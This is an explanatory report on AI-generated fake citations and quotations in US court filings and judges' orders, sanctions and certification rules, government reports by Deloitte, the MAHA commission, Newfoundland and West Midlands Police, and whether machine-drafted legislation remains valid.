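An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and then only has to show that the signer acted unreasonably. A judge who acts without such a request must find bad faith, at least in New York's federal courts. Judge Castel had acted on his own initiative, so the lawyers' evasions counted heavily against them. He also held that signing a paper without any inquiry was bad faith in itself.

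The 21-day period gives lawyers a reason to correct mistakes quickly. It also means some fabrications are never mentioned in court decisions, because the judge has nothing to rule on if the lawyer withdraws the paper in time.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. News reports, court opinions and librarians have recorded its size at several dates:

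| Date | Decisions listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 160 | Worldwide |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Worldwide |
| Late January 2026 or soon after | 979 | Worldwide |
| Start of June 2026 | 1,058 | United States only |

About 90 per cent of the 712 decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin told its reporter that he was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six by December.

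Charlotin lists a case in his database only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he makes a few exceptions for court decisions that a judge's office is suspected of writing with AI. A filing therefore gets into the database only if somebody notices the fabrication, the judge writes about it and Charlotin hears of the ruling. He calls the full number of fake citations "necessarily wider" than his list.

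The count could grow faster than the number of bad filings, because judges now know what to look for and readers send Charlotin examples. It could also grow more slowly, if judges tire of writing about the problem and ignore the false citations.

Courts often infer the use of AI from the kind of mistake. In the copy with 979 decisions, 42 of the 50 newest entries describe the AI tool only as "implied". Some of these errors may be human, since lawyers misquoted cases before chatbots existed, but few people would accidentally cite a non-existent case with a volume and page number.

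LexisNexis and Westlaw offer a rough check on Charlotin's count, because both attach a warning to any decision that discusses invented citations. In early June 2026 LexisNexis had 889 of these decisions and Westlaw had 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The three counts are close for federal cases, with about 720 in Charlotin's database, 673 on LexisNexis and 645 on Westlaw, but differ much more for state cases, with about 340, 216 and 152 respectively. State courts hear most American lawsuits, and many of their trial judges' rulings never reach a commercial database, so LexisNexis and Westlaw probably miss the most cases there.

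### Which lawyers file them

For the Stanford study *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, from *Mata* to October 2025. She read the court orders to find out which side had filed the paper, then looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 in total, including two government offices.

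Half of the 129 were lawyers working alone, and another 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of cases and the defendant in 31 per cent. The rest were matters, such as bankruptcies, without two clear sides. One family lawyer, William Panichi, got into trouble in four cases within 30 days.

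Pfefferkorn describes the typical offender as a small practice that represents a plaintiff and uses ChatGPT. Lawyers in such practices have little time and few colleagues to check their work, and some can't afford a good research service. But most American law practices are small, so they would make up much of the list of offenders even if every lawyer made mistakes at the same rate. Her sample also doesn't show which firms go uncaught. A lone lawyer suing a large company faces a well-staffed defence team that will look up each citation, but may check the company's citations less thoroughly.

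She left out 160 cases in which people had represented themselves. These cases already outnumbered the lawyers' cases, and by June 2026 they made up about 60 per cent of the US total.

### Specialist research tools

Courts or lawyers named the AI tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. Eighteen of those cases involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools that Westlaw sells to lawyers for legal research, and three involved such tools from LexisNexis.

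These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real cases and the model writes an answer from the results. This should make invented cases rarer, but the search can return the wrong case and the model can misstate what a case decided. The UNC librarians report that Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several such products and found that they hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. Pfefferkorn lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which were tested alongside OpenAI's GPT-4. Some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations.

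Magesh and colleagues published their rates in 2025, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rates can't be applied to the products of 2026. General-purpose models had done much worse in earlier tests, in which GPT-3.5 and two of its contemporaries hallucinated at least 75 per cent of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. The trend is encouraging, but as *Mata* showed, one false case in a brief can be enough to get a lawyer punished.

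### False quotations from real cases

As AI tools have improved, their errors have become harder to spot. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases.

*Fletcher* was an appeal of a trial judge's order that Shawn Jaffer and his firm pay about $33,000 for suing two companies without properly investigating their client's story. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, wrote the reply brief. The appeals judges found 16 fabricated quotations in it and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief attributed invented sentences to the Supreme Court and described a decision upholding a sanction as reversing it.

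A clerk who searched a database for the case names would have found the cases. But to discover the errors, someone had to open each decision and look for the quoted words.

Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, and she named several legal websites. The judges checked the case summaries on those sites and found none of the quotations. Asked directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief. They ordered her to pay $2,500.

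The brief was full of invented citations, but it was on the winning side. In January 2026, six weeks before they punished Hersh, the same judges had thrown out the sanctions against Jaffer, partly because the trial judge had not given him enough opportunity to defend himself.

### Who notices?

Bloomberg Law reports, as a general impression, that opposing lawyers often point out hallucinated cases and that judges sometimes discover them. Charlotin's database has columns for who used AI, what kind of error resulted and what the court did about it, but none for who noticed the error. A researcher could often work this out by reading the rulings, as Pfefferkorn did for firm size.

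Opponents caught the invented citations in *Mata*. In an Illinois case that ended in December 2025, opposing lawyers found fake citations in a motion by the Chicago Housing Authority's law firm. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, the defendants repeatedly flagged false citations before the court acted, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

In *Fletcher*, the judges issued the order that listed the errors. A reply brief is normally the last brief in an appeal, so the other side has no regular opportunity to answer it. In New York, Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. In *Suday v. Suday*, a family case, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the decisions that a self-represented litigant had cited, but it decided the appeal on its merits anyway.

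The clerk's office, which doesn't check citations, caught none of these errors.

Sometimes a court suspects a problem but doesn't confirm it. In January 2026 a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI without determining whether his brief contained anything false. Charlotin later ran the brief through his own checking software and found at least two hallucinations.

Nobody knows how many invented citations go undetected. They are most likely to be missed when the opposing party is absent or has no lawyer, or when the judge can decide the matter without relying on them. The harm may be small in that last case, but it is much greater when the judge does rely on a false citation.

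### When a fabrication enters a court order

In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce. Her husband had obtained it in 2022 after giving notice by publication, a method for defendants who can't be found. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, said he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge denied her request in an order that relied on two non-existent cases.

The order appeared to have come from the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The judge made the cases part of a binding decision by signing the order, whoever had put them there.

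Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. Lynch's reply didn't mention the accusation, and 11 of the 15 cases it cited either did not exist or had nothing to do with the point. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the appeals court's rules allow. It did not determine who, "or what", had inserted the cases.

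Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases helped her by rebutting that presumption, because anyone could see the defect in the order itself. An order that cited real cases but subtly misdescribed them might have survived. Shahid also had to be able to pursue an appeal, and the court had to agree to hear it, before the order could be overturned.

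Weeks later, two federal judges withdrew decisions that their own staff had prepared with AI.

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the results of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to them and to the defendants. CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. By then, shareholders suing another company had cited the opinion to support their own case, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025).

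Neals (2025) explained the errors in a letter that October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about them. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the school. Neals said that his staff normally put every opinion through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that this one was an early draft released by mistake. He has since put his ban on generative AI in writing. He did not explain how the court could issue a draft that nobody had reviewed as its decision.

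In his corrected opinion in late August, the judge again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The false quotations therefore probably didn't determine the result, although a judge who has announced a decision may be reluctant to reverse it.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July 2025 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order referred to parties, allegations and declarations that did not exist in the case. Both sides noticed the errors, and two days later the state's lawyers, after consulting the plaintiffs, asked him to clarify or correct the order. He replaced it the following day, removed the original from the public record and dated the new one 20 July, according to the Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers over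 Wingate's alleged use of AI*.

The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reported that Wingate at first blamed the problems on "clerical errors" and declined to say more. In his own October letter, he disclosed that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. He too said the court had released an early draft before the usual review.

If both explanations are correct, the errors got through because nobody in these offices carried out the review, and the orders took effect anyway. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that most judges have law clerks write a first draft, which the judges then edit closely. A judge who does this can catch a chatbot's mistakes in the same way as a clerk's, but an order binds people once the court issues it, even if the judge hasn't edited it.

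Grassley asked both judges to put the original orders back on the docket so that people could see what the courts had done. Neals replied that he had removed his so that nobody would rely on it. The legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw now serve both aims by keeping false citations visible under a warning and trying not to link them to anything. When Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, both databases at first loaded its full text, with links to further fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image, which readers can see but can't search or use to follow links.

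Courts in other countries have had the same problem. Charlotin lists a January 2026 case in the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, India, in which the AI user was a judge and four cases were invented.

### Fines, suspensions and dismissals

Courts have responded to false citations with anything from a warning to the end of the case. Dunst wrote in April 2025 that penalties were usually between $1,500 and $5,000. Some later penalties have been much larger, mainly because opposing parties now ask to be reimbursed for the cost of exposing the fabrications.

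| Case | Decision | Payments ordered | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 | Letters to client and judges |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* | December 2025 | $59,500 | – |
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* | February 2026 | $1,000 | Referral to disciplinary authorities |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 | – |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Early 2026 | $15,000 per lawyer, over $30,000 in fees, double costs | Referral to chief judge |
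| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | March 2026 | $15,500, over $94,000 in fees | Client's claims dismissed for good |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | March 2026 | Over $47,000 in fees | Three-month suspension, removal from case |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | March 2026 | Over $55,000 in fees | Referral with advice to find the lawyer incompetent |

These cases made the news or a librarian's list of notable examples, so their outcomes are harsher than usual. Among the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's January copy, courts had ordered a payment in four and given a warning in 18, and several of the others were still undecided. Even in May 2026, a federal judge in Maine required only that a lawyer take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

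Judges often punish lawyers more severely for covering up invented citations than for filing them. Castel and Elrod both indicated that the lawyers would have fared better if they had been candid. This encourages lawyers to admit their mistakes, which saves the court time, but it gives them less reason to check citations before filing, since they can still apologise if caught.

Dismissal can punish the wrong person. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* permanently lost their claims. The court blamed them as well as their lawyers, but a client usually can't tell whether a brief cites real cases. A payment to the opponent is easier to defend because it goes to the people who did the checking and gives future opponents a reason to check too.

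A referral to the bar, the body that licenses lawyers, may worry a lawyer more than a fine because it can end a career, but it takes effect only if the bar acts.

### Certification rules

Some courts have tried to get lawyers to check citations before they file. The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule under which anyone filing a document would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Judges, professors and lawyers submitted 13 comments, many saying that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

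In *Fletcher*, Elrod defended that choice and wrote that the existing rules are "well equipped" for these cases, but she also described the problem as "getting worse—not better". Both statements can be true if the rules punish offenders effectively but do little to prevent offences, as the counts suggest.

The main argument for a certificate is that it makes a busy lawyer stop at the right moment. But LoDuca signed the paper in *Mata* under penalty of perjury and still did not look up a single case. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks and then file false citations anyway. A rule about AI also depends on people admitting that they used it, and they may not know they did, because ordinary research software now has AI built in.

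Florida's Supreme Court avoided this difficulty in May 2026 by amending the state's rules. Filers must now verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", however they found them. The word "accurately" should also cover false quotations.

A stronger requirement is to make people file copies of the cases they cite. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana told a self-represented litigant to file a hard copy of every authority he cited. When Castel made a similar order in *Mata*, the lawyers filed fake copies, but these were fragments full of contradictions, which exposed the lawyers. A newer language model could write a complete and consistent opinion, so courts would need to require copies from an official source or a recognised database. Litigants without a subscription might struggle to comply, although several free websites carry many US decisions.

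### Have sanctions reduced the number of filings?

Recorded US court cases involving AI errors are becoming more frequent. According to the UIC librarians, federal courts dealt with 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Charlotin's database listed 117 US cases involving lawyers on 9 October 2025 and 239 on 18 February 2026. If lawyers accounted for 40 per cent of the 1,058 cases listed by June, their total had reached about 420. At that rate, new cases involving lawyers rose from roughly one a day to nearly two.

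This doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations may have fallen even as the number rose. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Courts also rule on filings after a delay. Hersh filed her brief about five months before the court punished her, so the large penalties of March 2026 could hardly have affected decisions published by June.

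There are reasons to expect the effect to be weak, though. Suppose, as an invented example, that courts catch one bad filing in ten and order a payment in one in ten of those. A $5,000 penalty then averages $50 per bad filing, less than an hour of checking citations costs. Embarrassment and the risk to a lawyer's licence add to the deterrent, but only for lawyers who think they might be caught. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that a case could be made up. After three years of publicity, few lawyers can still claim this, but some may believe a newer or more expensive tool has solved the problem.

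Self-represented litigants have no law licence to lose and often have little money. Courts had ordered only two of the 30 self-represented litigants among those 50 entries from January 2026 to pay anything. Most of the 30 probably had no other way to find a case that supported them, and a judge who fines such litigants heavily may in effect be punishing them for being unable to afford a lawyer.

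## What happens when a report or memo behind a decision contains machine-made errors?

A consultant's report or police briefing can settle a decision even though it binds nobody, and unlike a court filing, it rarely has to withstand scrutiny from an opponent or a judge. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, told Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group could only advise, and it relied on the police for its information. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, writes that the police argued so forcefully for a ban that the group had "little or no option but to accept" it. When the group met again to reconsider, the police gave it a report that mentioned a match that never took place.

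### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments. Its software handles more than 640,000 cases a month. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$439,142 to find out whether the system worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, with 46 recommendations.

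The report cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* six times, each time with page numbers, and attributed it to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who never wrote it. It also cited a second non-existent book under Crawford's name and a non-existent article under Carolyn Adams's. It attributed two sentences on unlawful debts to "Justice Davis", supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name was Davies, and her order has no such paragraphs.

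DEWR's staff had looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails that DEWR later released. Checking links could not expose the Crawford book, because the footnotes citing it had none. Ordinary searches were enough to find the fabrications, but nobody had made them in time. After the errors became public, officials looked up the references one by one and marked dozens for review. Many needed only a corrected year or an added co-author, but for others the officials wrote "unable to find" or "does not exist".

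The minister, Amanda Rishworth, was due to receive the report in August, attached to a short brief "for noting" that DEWR also released. The brief sorted the 46 recommendations into eight themes and listed the work already under way. A minister can take in all of that without opening the report or reading its footnotes. Welfare groups had received an advance copy of the recommendations two weeks earlier.

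On 13 August DEWR was still planning to publish the report. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about the Crawford and Adams citations, after hearing from an academic who studies welfare. Outsiders therefore needed at most nine days to find errors in a report that the department had had for seven weeks.

Deloitte wrote in its first draft reply that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance, the firm admitted that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format" citations. They had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but it informed Deloitte that nobody had told it AI had caused the false citations.

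A language model asked to complete a citation could easily supply a wrong page number. Such a request is a less convincing explanation for a whole book cited six times, because Deloitte says its staff had also given the tool the complete list of sources.

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the total. It maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations.

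That defence is strong for the main finding, that nobody could be sure the system followed the law. Deloitte's team examined the software and interviewed people who worked with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, separately concluded that officials had cancelled payments unlawfully. DEWR noted the overlap between the two reviews in July 2025, before anyone had questioned Deloitte's footnotes. It had also begun pausing penalties in July 2024, five months before it hired Deloitte, so the false citations can't have caused the pause.

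The defence is weaker where Deloitte relied on academic literature. For example, Deloitte needed accurate sources to support its finding that the system's heavy reliance on automation did not reflect "contemporary practice or theories". The journalist also questioned whether an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title, supported the firm's argument for modular software. Deloitte called the apparent conflict "largely academic in nature". Correcting the title would not settle their disagreement about what Carney had argued.

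The corrections also suggest that at least one of the report's original footnotes gave no real support to the text. It cited a non-existent article by Adams, supposedly about lessons from the social security system. In DEWR's spreadsheet, the entry under "Deloitte reference" is a real article by Adams about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office. If an article on such a different subject could replace the original, the sentence in the report probably didn't depend on either, which supports Deloitte's claim that the findings survived.

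DEWR posted the corrected report on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, according to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). DEWR (2025) described the update as "a small number of corrections". On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised and conceded that its staff had not followed the appropriate review processes. DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 with further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department plans to restart the penalty system in phases from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

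### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children. The commission's 14 members included the agriculture secretary and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, according to AllSides' *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies* (2025). The commission called its work an "evidence-based foundation" for new policies and supported it with 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

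About a week later, the news site NOTUS reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The commission's report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, but she was surprised to hear of it when NOTUS contacted her. The commission's members had put their authority behind the report, but that doesn't show that any of them had read its footnotes.

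The evidence of AI use in the MAHA report is indirect. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, reported that experts said titles of non-existent papers and misdescriptions of real ones are typical of machine-written text. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

NOTUS also found dozens of broken links and wrong issue numbers. Formatting could explain some of these, but not a paper that its supposed author never wrote. Another researcher, Farber, denied writing a study listed under his name. He told NOTUS that similar research he had done would not have supported the report's conclusion either, because it covered one Medicaid programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015, while the report described the whole country in 2025. Journalists also found real studies that the report misrepresented.

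The commission's updated version replaced the false citations with sources that supported its findings. According to Tuquero, it also changed how it presented the findings in some places. The commission would not have needed to reword the findings if only the references had been wrong.

The problems with the report's sources were concentrated in the sections on children's screen time, medication and anxiety, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. The seven sources involved are little more than 1 per cent of the report's 522 footnotes, and the rest of the report may have been better supported. But an official who consulted it about medication would have met a higher error rate than that average suggests.

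The report was supposed to lead to policy recommendations later in 2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $500 million for Kennedy's programme, according to NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). The White House corrected the report but did not withdraw it.

### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. The 418-page document made 110 recommendations and took 18 months to prepare. On 12 September, the broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the sources cited in the document did not exist, and the government confirmed this.

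The education minister, Bernard Davis, said the same day that he didn't know how the errors had occurred. He nevertheless ruled out AI, calling the idea "preposterous", according to VOCM (2025). Some of the false citations matched examples that a style guide had marked as fictitious, as described in DigiconAsia's *Fake citations spark debate over Newfoundland education plan* (2025). A language model could have reproduced them from its training text, or a person could have copied them as templates and forgotten to replace them.

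A new government's education department instead blamed AI for the false citations and hinted that they had arisen within government, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The department did not explain who had used which tool. If the errors did arise within government, they may have entered the text after its academic authors had finished their work, in which case the authors' own checks would not have been enough to catch them.

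Davis did not think the errors harmed the Accord's credibility, although he did not yet know where they had come from. VOCM reported that Dale Lambe, the president of the teachers' association, remained optimistic about the Accord but said teachers now had to look at its recommendations differently. By Davis's count the Accord had 450 citations, so about 3 per cent were known to be false. Many recommendations may have rested on other evidence, but to find out which ones did, someone would have to match each false source to the claim it supported.

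The province hired an outside firm to check every reference. In October the department expected to finish the revised Accord within weeks, but it later postponed publication until 2026. The premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of the government's AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

False citations in another of the province's reports went unnoticed for much longer. Deloitte's 526-page plan for staffing the health service cost nearly C$1.6 million and came out in May 2025. In November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to. The Accord had probably given journalists a reason to check it.

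The plan used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, according to Fortune (2025). A false source can directly change the result of such an analysis. Suppose a hospital pays every nurse a $10,000 bonus to stay. If, according to a cited study, one in five stays only because of the bonus, each nurse kept costs $50,000. If the true figure is one in twenty, each costs $200,000, and the money might be better spent on recruitment. An official who reads only the recommendation could not tell that the study did not exist.

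### The match that never took place

Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police at first planned for visiting supporters to attend. The force changed its mind after speaking to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October the safety advisory group told Aston Villa to give the visitors no tickets.

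The decision drew heavy public criticism, so the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The chair called this a "wholly fresh consideration of the issue". According to the police report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, as a quick check of a fixture list would have shown.

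Cooke listed this among eight inaccuracies in the report. The police wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, while the Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report and repeated this to members of Parliament on 6 January 2026. Someone else at the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford then acknowledged this in a letter to Parliament, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He left his post soon afterwards.

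The group had given its advice eight days before it received the report containing the invented match, so that error can't explain the original decision to ban the supporters, although Computing's headline placed it "behind" the ban. Copilot may still have influenced the decision through claims about Amsterdam, where disorder had been the "tipping point" for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee doesn't identify the claims or say when the police made the query, so outsiders can't tell how far AI influenced the original decision.

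The force had several chances to catch the errors. A senior commander wrote the report, and the force's most senior level approved it. But the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it, and some of the material bypassed the unit that normally checks such information. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief, had influenced the assessment. Officers would have found a false answer from Copilot easier to accept if it fitted what they already expected of the supporters.

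Nobody involved in the decision had a strong reason to challenge the police either. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban, and the committee thought earlier consultation might have produced contrary views. The errors about Amsterdam became public because somebody leaked the report to The Sunday Times, which asked the Dutch police about it. The newspaper published its story on 23 November, a month after the police wrote the report and 17 days after the match.

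In December Guildford told the committee that the ban had rested on "a very careful assessment". Some of that assessment was sound. The committee agreed that the match was high-risk, and the police had reliable intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". But this was largely a danger to the visiting supporters, and the police had emphasised the danger those supporters posed. An accurate report might still have led to a ban, or the group might have considered keeping the visitors apart from everyone else, as police forces do at other risky matches. The errors therefore affected the main reason the police gave for the ban.

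### Who found the errors

The table covers the four documents that attracted the most scrutiny.

| Document | What was false | AI use | Who exposed it | How soon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's Australian report | Books, articles and a judge's words | Admitted | An academic and a newspaper | Nine days or less after publication | Partial refund, recommendations kept |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | Seven sources | Inferred | Journalists who contacted a listed author | About a week after publication | Sources replaced, some findings reworded |
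| Education Accord | At least 15 sources | Denied by a minister, later accepted by the department | Journalists and educators | Within six weeks of publication | New version promised for 2026 |
| West Midlands Police report | A match and claims about Amsterdam | Denied, then admitted | A newspaper, with the Dutch police | A month after the police wrote it | Match already played without the visitors |

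In every case, outsiders exposed the errors after the document had passed through the office that commissioned or wrote it. Australia's finance department, which oversees the government's contract with Deloitte, also learned of the problem from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

Crawford and Keyes could spot the mistake more easily than any official because they knew what they had written. When a language model attributes an invented paper to a real researcher, that researcher can expose the mistake immediately. Crawford and Keyes did the checking that an opposing lawyer does in court, but only after the document was public.

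A memo that stays inside a ministry never reaches such a person. Without the leak, the Dutch police would probably not have noticed the West Midlands report. The known cases therefore come mainly from published reports on subjects that journalists already cared about, and are weak evidence of how often internal memos contain the same errors. They also include more of the mistakes that are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a cited book doesn't exist, but showing that a report misread a real study takes an expert and more time.

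None of the four discoveries reversed a decision. In Australia, the errors were in a report that mostly supported what officials were already doing, and in Birmingham the discovery came too late.

### What a corrected report can prove

Authors who say that the substance stands may be right, since a true conclusion can have a false footnote. One way to test this is to remove the false source and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. Authors correcting a report usually keep the conclusion instead and look for a real source that agrees with it, as the commission did when it replaced its citations. On most policy questions a determined author can find one, so a corrected report with the same recommendations is weak evidence that they were sound from the start.

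The Ombudsman's investigation is better evidence for Deloitte's main finding than the firm's own review, because the Ombudsman had no stake in the report. Deloitte had sold the report for A$439,142, so it had an interest in finding that only the footnotes were wrong.

Josh Lepawsky, a geographer at Memorial University in Newfoundland, distinguishes invented citations from ordinary errors and says that they "essentially demolish the trustworthiness of the material", as quoted in Memorial University's *MUN academics say fabricated citations may have been produced using AI* (2025). His claim is more persuasive about the parts of a report that readers can't check, but it goes too far if it means that every finding is worthless. Deloitte's documents, for example, also cite interviews that readers can't check because the records are "held on file" and not open to the public. Officials marked those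 references as accurate, but outside readers have to trust the firm, which cited a non-existent book six times.

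## Is a legal text less valid because a machine drafted it?

A statute binds people whether or not they trust its drafter, unlike a report, which loses influence when readers stop trusting its author. The usual explanation is that a text becomes law when an authorised body adopts it by the right procedure, regardless of who or what wrote it. As of October 2026, no court is known to have struck down a statute or regulation because a machine drafted it. This is only weak evidence that such a challenge would fail, since drafters seldom disclose their use of AI and opponents can't challenge what they don't know about. Older rules about how laws are made are a better guide to what a court would do.

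### The enrolled-bill rule

Before a bill goes to the U.S. President, Congress prepares a final copy, the enrolled bill, which the presiding officers of both chambers sign. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), Marshall Field & Co. and other importers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that an 1890 tariff act was invalid because the enrolled copy left out a section that both chambers had passed. The Court rejected the argument, holding that once the presiding officers have signed a bill, the President has approved it and the State Department has received it, courts must accept it as the bill Congress passed. The Court later applied the same rule to an act of a territorial legislature, although the challengers claimed that someone had removed provisions after the final vote.

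If courts won't hear evidence that Congress voted on different words, they are unlikely to care who chose the words. But the rule settles only what Congress enacted, and courts can still strike down an act for its content. The importers also argued that the tariff act gave legislative power to the President, and the Court considered that argument before rejecting it.

A similar argument, that a legislature gives away its power when it uses a chatbot, would probably fail because a draft has no effect until the legislature votes for it. The argument would be much stronger against a statute that told an agency to charge whatever fee a language model calculates.

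Not every US state follows the federal rule. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Young v. Galloway* (1945) lists three approaches. Some states treat the signed bill as beyond challenge, while others require the legislature's journals to show that it followed the constitution at each stage. Oregon presumed that a signed bill was valid if the journals were silent on matters they didn't have to record. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Kelley v. Marron* (1915) sorted the cases into four groups and found that they couldn't be reconciled. Even the strictest approach wouldn't help someone who objected to machine drafting, because the constitutional steps are ones such as readings, votes and signatures, and a chatbot's draft can go through all of them.

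### Ghostwriters and model bills

Legislators have long voted on laws that staff, legislative counsel and lobbyists wrote. In 2019 a joint investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model bills, which companies and interest groups write for legislators to copy. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copies, of which more than 2,100 had become law. Many people objected to the lobbyists' influence, but the copying did not make the laws invalid.

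A section of Barry Finegold's ChatGPT-assisted bill in Massachusetts, quoted by Rabanos and Spaić, likewise attributes any errors to the bill's human authors and not to the language model.

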